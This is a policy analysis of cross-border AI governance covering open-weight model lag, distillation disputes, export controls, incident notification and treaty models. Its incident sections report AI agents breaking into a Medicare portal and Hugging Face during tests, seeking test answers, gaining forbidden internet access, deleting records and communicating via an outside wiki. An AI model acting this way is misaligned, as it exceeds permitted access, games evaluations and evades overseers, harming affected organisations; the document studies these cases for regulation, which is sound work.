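When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in other countries can download the whole model. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights later. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, a common form of compression, the parameters fill about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over three hours. Running the model is harder, since just holding it in memory takes about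 ten high-end AI chips. Many users will therefore rent it from a cloud company. A national regulator can still control use through those companies, but not use by a group that has its own chips.

A rule on release has to work before publication, because afterwards users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot monitor use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

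### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open model is several months behind the best closed one, people can avoid a safeguard on the closed model after several months by downloading an open substitute.

Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the data. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back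 their best models.

The newest estimate is shorter, but it uses a different index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so lags quoted on release day are the shortest.

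The lag seems to be longer for hacking ability, which matters more to safety than a general score. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and got about as far as a model nearly seven months older on the networks. Fully breaking into one of the networks took 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured gaps of six to ten months.

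CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, CAISI had also estimated an eight-month lag for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index in *The Epoch Brief*, and warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives another estimate, looking at how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a third, and lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

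| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Lag in months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Many benchmarks combined | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | Open models may be tuned to public benchmarks |
| AISI, July | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 | Few networks, without active defenders |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | About 4.4 | Depends on a fitted trend |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | About 7 | A single kind of task |
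| Mantell and Stewart, October | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 | Some scores rest on few tests |
| Raschka, December | One general index | 3, or 6 for American models | Leaves out private models |

The rows in the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. AISI thought the cyber gap was narrowing, but the leading closed models improved sharply in April, and Epoch's later figure may partly reflect that improvement. Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and seven months.

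### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The disputes of 2026 are about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified each company, and specific researchers at DeepSeek, from network data and records of the requests. Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said the company moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during the campaign. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the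 complaint a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The US government took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in an April memo that such campaigns let foreigners release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI said it had interrupted a campaign by Moonshot, according to Erard's *OpenAI dispara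 contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA* (2026).

China rejects these allegations. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

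Kratsios said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked the claim, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He said Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's performance to original architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers also thought the claim lacked evidence.

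Xia's arithmetic is less decisive than it sounds. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June, which makes the gap five weeks. A developer can also add distilled data late in training, and it could have used earlier Claude models for months. But none of that shows how much Claude contributed to K3. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures in the wider dispute do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. The evidence that companies queried American models on a huge scale is much stronger than the evidence about what they gained.

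The main concern for safety rules is that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that this is likely. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a developer collects the answers it wants to reproduce and has little reason to collect refusals. Alder could require its developers to verify customers and report suspicious traffic, but once someone has trained a copy, Alder's rules apply to it only if a company offers it in Alder. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American plan would frighten Chinese labs.

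### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads an open model, possibly before the developer has released the model, finished testing it or added safeguards. Transferring a file the size of Kimi K3 would take only hours, unless the developer limits how much data can leave its servers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the think tank RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer, from ordinary software flaws to recruiting an employee, and concludes that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

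The developer's home country can require better security, and so can any country whose market the developer wants to enter, as the EU does. After a theft, the most useful rule is a duty to warn others quickly. If the thief keeps the weights private, defenders elsewhere may go on believing that no hostile actor has the capability, and none of the lags in the table would reveal that one does.

### Reaching the same capability independently

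A developer can also reach the same capability without access to the first model, and this takes less compute every year as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical model fitted to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, or in 17 or 47 months at the ends of the interval. Performance here means how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can do anything dangerous.

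More recent models suggest that training can take much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the general index after an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 training operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, scores 148 with about an eleventh of that, and the margins of error overlap. The difference doesn't amount to an elevenfold improvement in six months, because an Alibaba model had scored 146 with even less compute shortly before GPT-5 came out, Epoch marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative, and distillation may have saved Moonshot some work.

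The comparison is awkward for compute thresholds. Kimi K2.5 comes close to GPT-5 but falls below both the European and the Californian lines.

Border controls cannot stop an idea that several research groups are close to having. For instance, Huang says that Moonshot's new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, achieves with 20 trillion tokens of data what would otherwise take 40 trillion, which halves the cost. If that is right and others learn the method, everyone will need less compute. Then only the countries where the next developer trains or sells its model can regulate it.

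### How long a national safeguard lasts

Suppose a developer in Alder releases a closed model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Alder requires a safeguard that stops customers from using it for attacks. Some months later, a developer in Birch publishes an equivalent open model without the safeguard. Anyone, including people in Alder, can then use the capability.

Let L be the lag before the unprotected equivalent appears, D the time a defence needs, and H any head start that defenders get before the first model's release. The margin of safety is

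H + L − D.

A negative value means attackers have the capability for that many months before the defence is finished. The table uses AISI's range of four to seven months for L and assumes no head start. The defence times are invented.

| Defence | Months needed | Margin if L is 4 | Margin if L is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker fixes a flaw and updates its users | 1 | +3 | +6 |
| A hospital group finds and patches flaws in its servers | 6 | −2 | +1 |
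| The hospitals replace scanners whose software nobody maintains | 24 | −20 | −17 |

If Alder also made the developer give vetted defenders the model two months before release, every margin would improve by two months. The servers would then be safe in time even with the shorter lag, but the scanners would still be exposed for at least 15 months. Even without early access, Alder's safeguard helps by cutting the hospitals' exposure from 24 months to between 17 and 20. However much Alder tightens its safeguard, only Birch can lengthen L, by restricting what its developer publishes. This is the main argument for a common rule on releasing weights.

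The lag can also be longer than average after a sudden advance. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scores 165 on Epoch's cyber index, and in late October the best open model was still at 160. Those scores are close enough that it is debatable whether open models have caught up. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

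Even the browser maker's surplus offers less protection than it appears to. A security fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and developers of open-source software often publish the fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Because an open model can already do this, L is zero for these attacks, and the only remedy is to shorten D.

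A wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert, who had earlier played down the danger, takes this as a sign that the system is working, because the strain comes from people finding and patching flaws. However, he expects the number of flaws to take a long time to level off.

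### Controls at the border

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Chips are easier to control than model weights or ideas because customs officers can stop physical goods. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

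If compute were all that mattered, a country with a seventh of another's compute would need nearly three halvings of the compute requirement to catch up, which would take about two years at Ho and colleagues' estimated rate. The best Chinese open models are three to seven months behind. The calculation is crude, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one company can put into one model, but the difference between the two figures is too big to ignore. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, learn from published research, design more efficient models and, if the American accusations are right, distil American models. Anthropic concludes that distillation makes chip controls look weaker than they are, and adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that the controls delay Chinese developers by much.

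The US government has also tried to control model weights directly. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026, brief export controls led Anthropic to temporarily switch off its Fable and Mythos models, according to Сизов (2026) in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*.

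China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

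The exemption is sensible, but it means that the draft does nothing about the Chinese open models already in use abroad. New open-source releases would still need an export licence, though through a simplified process. Beijing could end up with a say over which Chinese weights the rest of the world may download, and it might use that to hold back a model because it is dangerous or merely because it is valuable.

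### The case for open weights

The June switch-off is a good argument for open weights. Anthropic's foreign customers had no say in Washington's decision. A hospital running a downloaded model could have carried on, because nobody else can withdraw its copy or change how it behaves. It would also have kept its patients' data on its own machines. AISI counts these among the benefits of open models, along with lower cost and the freedom to adapt a model to particular tasks. The lower cost also helps attackers. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4 Pro.

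Independence matters most to countries without a frontier developer. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. A rule that allowed only closed models would leave such countries permanently dependent on a few foreign companies and the governments that regulate them.

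Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking the developer, and AISI relies on this for some of its safety research. But examining the weights doesn't fully show what data the model was trained on. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Most of these examples involve models far from the frontier, so a restriction on the few models with dangerous capabilities would not affect them. That reply works less well against the argument from independence. A government that worries about losing access to American models wants a substitute that is nearly as good, and an open model that good also ends the protection Alder's safeguard provides. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

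## Incidents that start in one country and do harm in another

Models take time to spread, but an AI agent can harm people abroad within hours without its weights leaving the developer's servers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own using software and websites. In 2026, two Californian companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were training or testing agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Some of the models were never on sale anywhere.

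### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed using almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

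The harm was small. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

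The Australian prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the notice then spent nine days inside the Australian government. A duty to notify would have saved most of the 29 days, and a contact point with staff on call would have saved most of the nine. Only better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the first 54. In terms of the subsidiarity test, Australia could have fixed its handling of incoming notices on its own, but it had no access to the logs in which OpenAI found the breach.

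### Break-ins during security tests

In July, OpenAI models that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face is an American company with offices in New York and Paris, and developers around the world use its platform to share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype it had never intended to release.

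The Record reports that the intruders accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and service credentials, but that the company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its platform. Such tampering could have harmed users in many countries.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company on 21 July. People familiar with the investigation, quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI's August account describes notices to companies but none to a government.

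An OpenAI team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare breach, but the people who later led the response did not know how significant this was. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a warning about the Hugging Face case on 24 July. Nobody had yet told Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government's systems five weeks earlier.

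OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic identified the cases on 24 July and began contacting the organisations three days later. By the end of the month it had reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third.

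In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in tests built by an outside contractor, in which Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access when they did. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. One model had downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, had set off an attack that reached 15 outside systems it had not chosen as targets.

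Anthropic has not named the organisations or their countries, so these cases may all have stayed within the United States. The Hugging Face break-in also mainly involved two American companies. Only the Medicare breach clearly crossed a border. The other cases are still relevant because none of them depended on where the victim was. An agent that escapes from a test in one country can reach a hospital in another as easily as one nearby.

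### Which laws applied

Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia and the United States, but the main offences require that someone intended the access. OpenAI said the Medicare breach was unintentional, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face charges. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, advises that existing criminal and privacy laws may apply to unauthorised access involving AI. Privacy law offered little basis for action in the Medicare case because the agent accessed no personal information.

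Australia had no frontier AI law. California's SB 53 covered OpenAI, but it requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk has become real. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face case might qualify on that ground, but the Medicare breach almost certainly does not. Reports go to California's emergency services office, and the statute allows officials to pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not provide for telling a foreign government.

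### Whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody can buy

Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. Lawmakers sensibly did not want product rules to discourage testing, because that is how developers discover dangers. But the exclusion makes no exception for a test that damages somebody else's computers.

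Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The best textual support is recital 97, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties may apply if either condition fails. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next product could well be essential to providing it. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of their most powerful models, as well as from their sale and use.

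On the other side, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override one, and Article 2(8) excludes the testing of unreleased prototypes. The Act also regulates the EU market, and a prototype that only OpenAI's researchers use has not entered that market, even if it breaks into a European server. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial to gather data outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

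The argument that the EU AI Act does not apply looks stronger for a prototype the developer never planned to release than for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of those models became products, and Article 55 extends their providers' duties back into development. The gap in coverage is therefore widest for internal research models, which can be more capable than anything the company sells.

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. It did so only after Reuters had broken the story (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to Cornelißen. This suggests that OpenAI's lawyers thought the risk of not filing was too high, though filing is not an admission that the law required a report. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay",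 but the Commission's spokesman would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

Even the broadest reading would not have helped Australia, because the Act is concerned with risks to the EU.

### What the nuclear and health treaties require

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state where it happens must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The duty covers private operators' facilities as well as the state's own. Each party must also name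 a contact point that is available around the clock. The United States and China are parties.

The International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, require earlier notice. A state has 48 hours to assess a report of a worrying outbreak, and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event might become an international emergency. For most diseases, a state must give notice if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

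A rule like the nuclear convention's would probably have let the United States say nothing about an incident like the Medicare breach, because the effect in Australia was too slight to matter for safety. The United States would probably have had to report it under a rule like the health regulations', since the event was unexpected and had already crossed a border. The health model seems better for AI because a minor incident may be the first sign of a capability or fault that later does serious harm. However, it would also produce many more reports, most of them about events that led to nothing serious.

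Both treaties have a record of late or missing notice. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a city website. They asked China for confirmation the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply.

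Neither treaty sets a penalty for late notice, and prompt notice can harm whoever gives it. In November 2021, South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of countries restricted travel from the region within days. A developer that reports an escaped agent might lose customers to a rival that doesn't report one.

A nuclear accident or an epidemic is hard to hide, because other countries have radiation monitors and the WHO may act on unofficial reports. An AI intrusion is easier to miss. Hugging Face caught the agents itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic first contacted had noticed nothing. Any treaty on AI incidents would therefore need to require the developer's home government to warn the countries affected. It would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and report incidents to that government, which may not otherwise learn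 of them.

Governments would worry that a notice could reveal an unfixed security flaw and that the recipient might exploit it. A first notice could avoid most of that risk by giving only the date, the systems affected and a person to call, with the technical details to follow after repairs. The US government might still hesitate to tell the Chinese government that a Chinese network was vulnerable, but both sides in the Cold War agreed to the nuclear convention despite the same problem.

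### What governments have done since

Australia has reacted most strongly. On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in the country. According to the Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), these include a new regulator, compulsory breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans "significant penalties".

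The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents' cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company liable without proof that it intended the intrusion. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese said in *Press conference* that parliament would legislate "early next year".

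A duty on companies that operate in Australia could close much of the gap that the AI Act leaves. It could cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the company does other business in Australia, as OpenAI does. It would have little effect on a developer with no Australian customers, staff or assets.

In September, the European Commission insisted that its existing law applied. Cornelißen recounts that its spokesman, Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials can learn from those tests what the two models can do, but not what is happening inside the companies' research programmes.

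OpenAI said there was no "clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training, testing or use, and promised its own framework, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A company can adopt such a framework faster than a parliament can pass a law, but the company also decides which incidents count and how soon to report them.

No treaty requires one government to warn another about an AI incident. The nearest arrangements cover cyberattacks in general. Inside the EU, national authorities must inform other affected member states of a significant incident, but the process normally starts with a report from the victim. Since 2024 the United Nations has run a voluntary directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. Under the UN's voluntary norms, a state that suffers an attack should contact the state the attack came from.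 Australia could not have done that in July or August, because only OpenAI could have known there had been a breach.

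## Agreements that fix a common core and leave the rest to states

Governments have shared minimum safety standards for aircraft since the 1940s and minimum capital standards for banks since the 1980s, while leaving most regulation of both industries to individual states. Unlike the two European doctrines, these regimes include the United States and China. They differ from each other mainly in what happens to a state that does not meet the standards.

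### Aviation: a state may differ, but others may refuse its aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. Its council adopts technical standards on matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. This has let governments update the rules as aircraft changed without renegotiating the treaty.

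Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. Article 33 discourages this, because other states need to recognise a state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum. If AI had the same rules and a twenty-day minimum for weapons tests, Birch could keep its ten-day minimum by giving notice of the difference, but Alder could refuse Birch's models.

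For decades ICAO had little idea which states kept to the standards, because many never reported where their own rules differed. In 1999 it began compulsory audits, which examine a state's regulator, not its airlines. If the auditors find a serious gap and the state does not fix it, ICAO publishes a warning and leaves the response to other governments. It published one about Thailand in June 2015. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

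Flying has become far safer under this system. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of that improvement, so not all of it can be attributed to the treaty. Safety also still varies between countries despite the common minimum. The risk in the worst-performing group of countries was more than thirty times that in the best.

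In the best-known recent failure, regulators abroad relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. For aircraft designs, this reliance rests mostly on separate agreements between regulators. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. European and Canadian regulators then did their own reviews before letting it fly again.

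This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because the regulators with the most expertise in frontier models are likely to be in the countries that host the developers. Other states will have an obvious reason to rely on these regulators, who will also be under the most pressure to approve models.

### Banking: stricter rules for the banks that could bring down others

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has no power to bind anyone, but its members promise to write its standards into their own law. In 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Countries may require more capital than this minimum, and several do.

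After the 2008 crisis the committee tightened the minimum and added a surcharge of 1% to 3.5% for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. The surcharge applies to about thirty banks. Supervisors score each bank on its size, its links to other banks, how easily others could replace its services, its complexity and its business abroad, and can then use their judgment to adjust the score. The largest international banks held high-quality capital worth about 7% of their risk-weighted assets in 2011 and about 13% a decade later. Investors were also demanding safer banks, so regulation explains only part of the increase.

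The committee reviews its members' laws and publishes grades. In 2014 its reviewers found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Other members imposed no penalty, and the EU kept several of its departures from the committee's standards for years. Thailand had much stronger reasons to reform than the EU did.

Two bank failures in March 2023 are directly relevant to AI thresholds. They show that a threshold can leave out an institution that turns out to matter, and that an institution above it can meet the measured standard and still fail. Silicon Valley Bank, with roughly $200 billion in assets, was not on the global list, and since 2018 American lawmakers and regulators had loosened the rules for banks of its size. When it collapsed, the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. Nine days after the collapse, Switzerland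 arranged the takeover of Credit Suisse, which was on the list and held more capital than the rules required.

Behn and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that banks also lower their scores by shrinking the relevant activities at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. An AI developer could even more easily stop a training run just short of a compute threshold.

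### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adapts the aviation model by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian frontier AI meets a common minimum. National regulators would still deal with developers, which should make it easier for host countries to keep commercial secrets from foreign inspectors.

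Uncertified countries would lose trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Countries might have to adopt both restrictions to get and keep their own certificates. This would give governments a reason to join in sanctions, whereas normally a government that imposes them bears a cost and can only hope that others will follow.

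Certification would also close the main route for regulatory arbitrage. In the worked example, the developer moved to Birch because moving cost $200 million a year, while complying with Alder's training rule would have cost $250 million. If Alder refused models from an uncertified Birch, the developer would also lose its $600 million profit in Alder. Moving would then cost $800 million, so the developer would stay and comply.

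Money-laundering rules provide some evidence that listing countries works. The Financial Action Task Force, on which the proposal is partly based, lists countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that countries on its "grey list" lost capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP on average. But those countries need foreign capital more than the rest of the world needs them. If the United States were uncertified, Alder would have to cut its hospitals off from most of the leading models, which it probably wouldn't do.

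The import ban is also very broad, which makes it hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used a model from Birch to design a car's brakes. A ban on offering the model itself would be narrower and much easier to enforce, though it would leave Birch's carmakers free to use the model and export the cars.

### A binding core for extreme risks

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, starts from the banking model, in which governments agreed on special rules for the few banks that threatened everyone and left most other regulation national. It proposes three layers for AI.

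The first layer is a binding treaty on loss of control and on the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover only models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation, including shared testing methods, common formats for incident reports and mutual recognition of assessments. States would decide everything else, including deployment rules and policy on content, data and industry.

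The treaty's main attraction is that it is narrow. Stauffacher argues that rivals could negotiate it without accepting each other's views on speech or privacy, because it would apply the same rules to any model with the same capabilities.

But the threshold could miss dangerous models, much as banking thresholds left Silicon Valley Bank outside the strictest rules. A model must exceed the compute figure *and* show exceptional capability, so a dangerous model trained with as little compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would not be covered. Applying the rules to models that meet either condition would fix this, but it would also cover more developers. Requiring a model to be well ahead of the state of the art would also exclude the second developer to reach a dangerous capability, even if its safeguards were worse than the first developer's.

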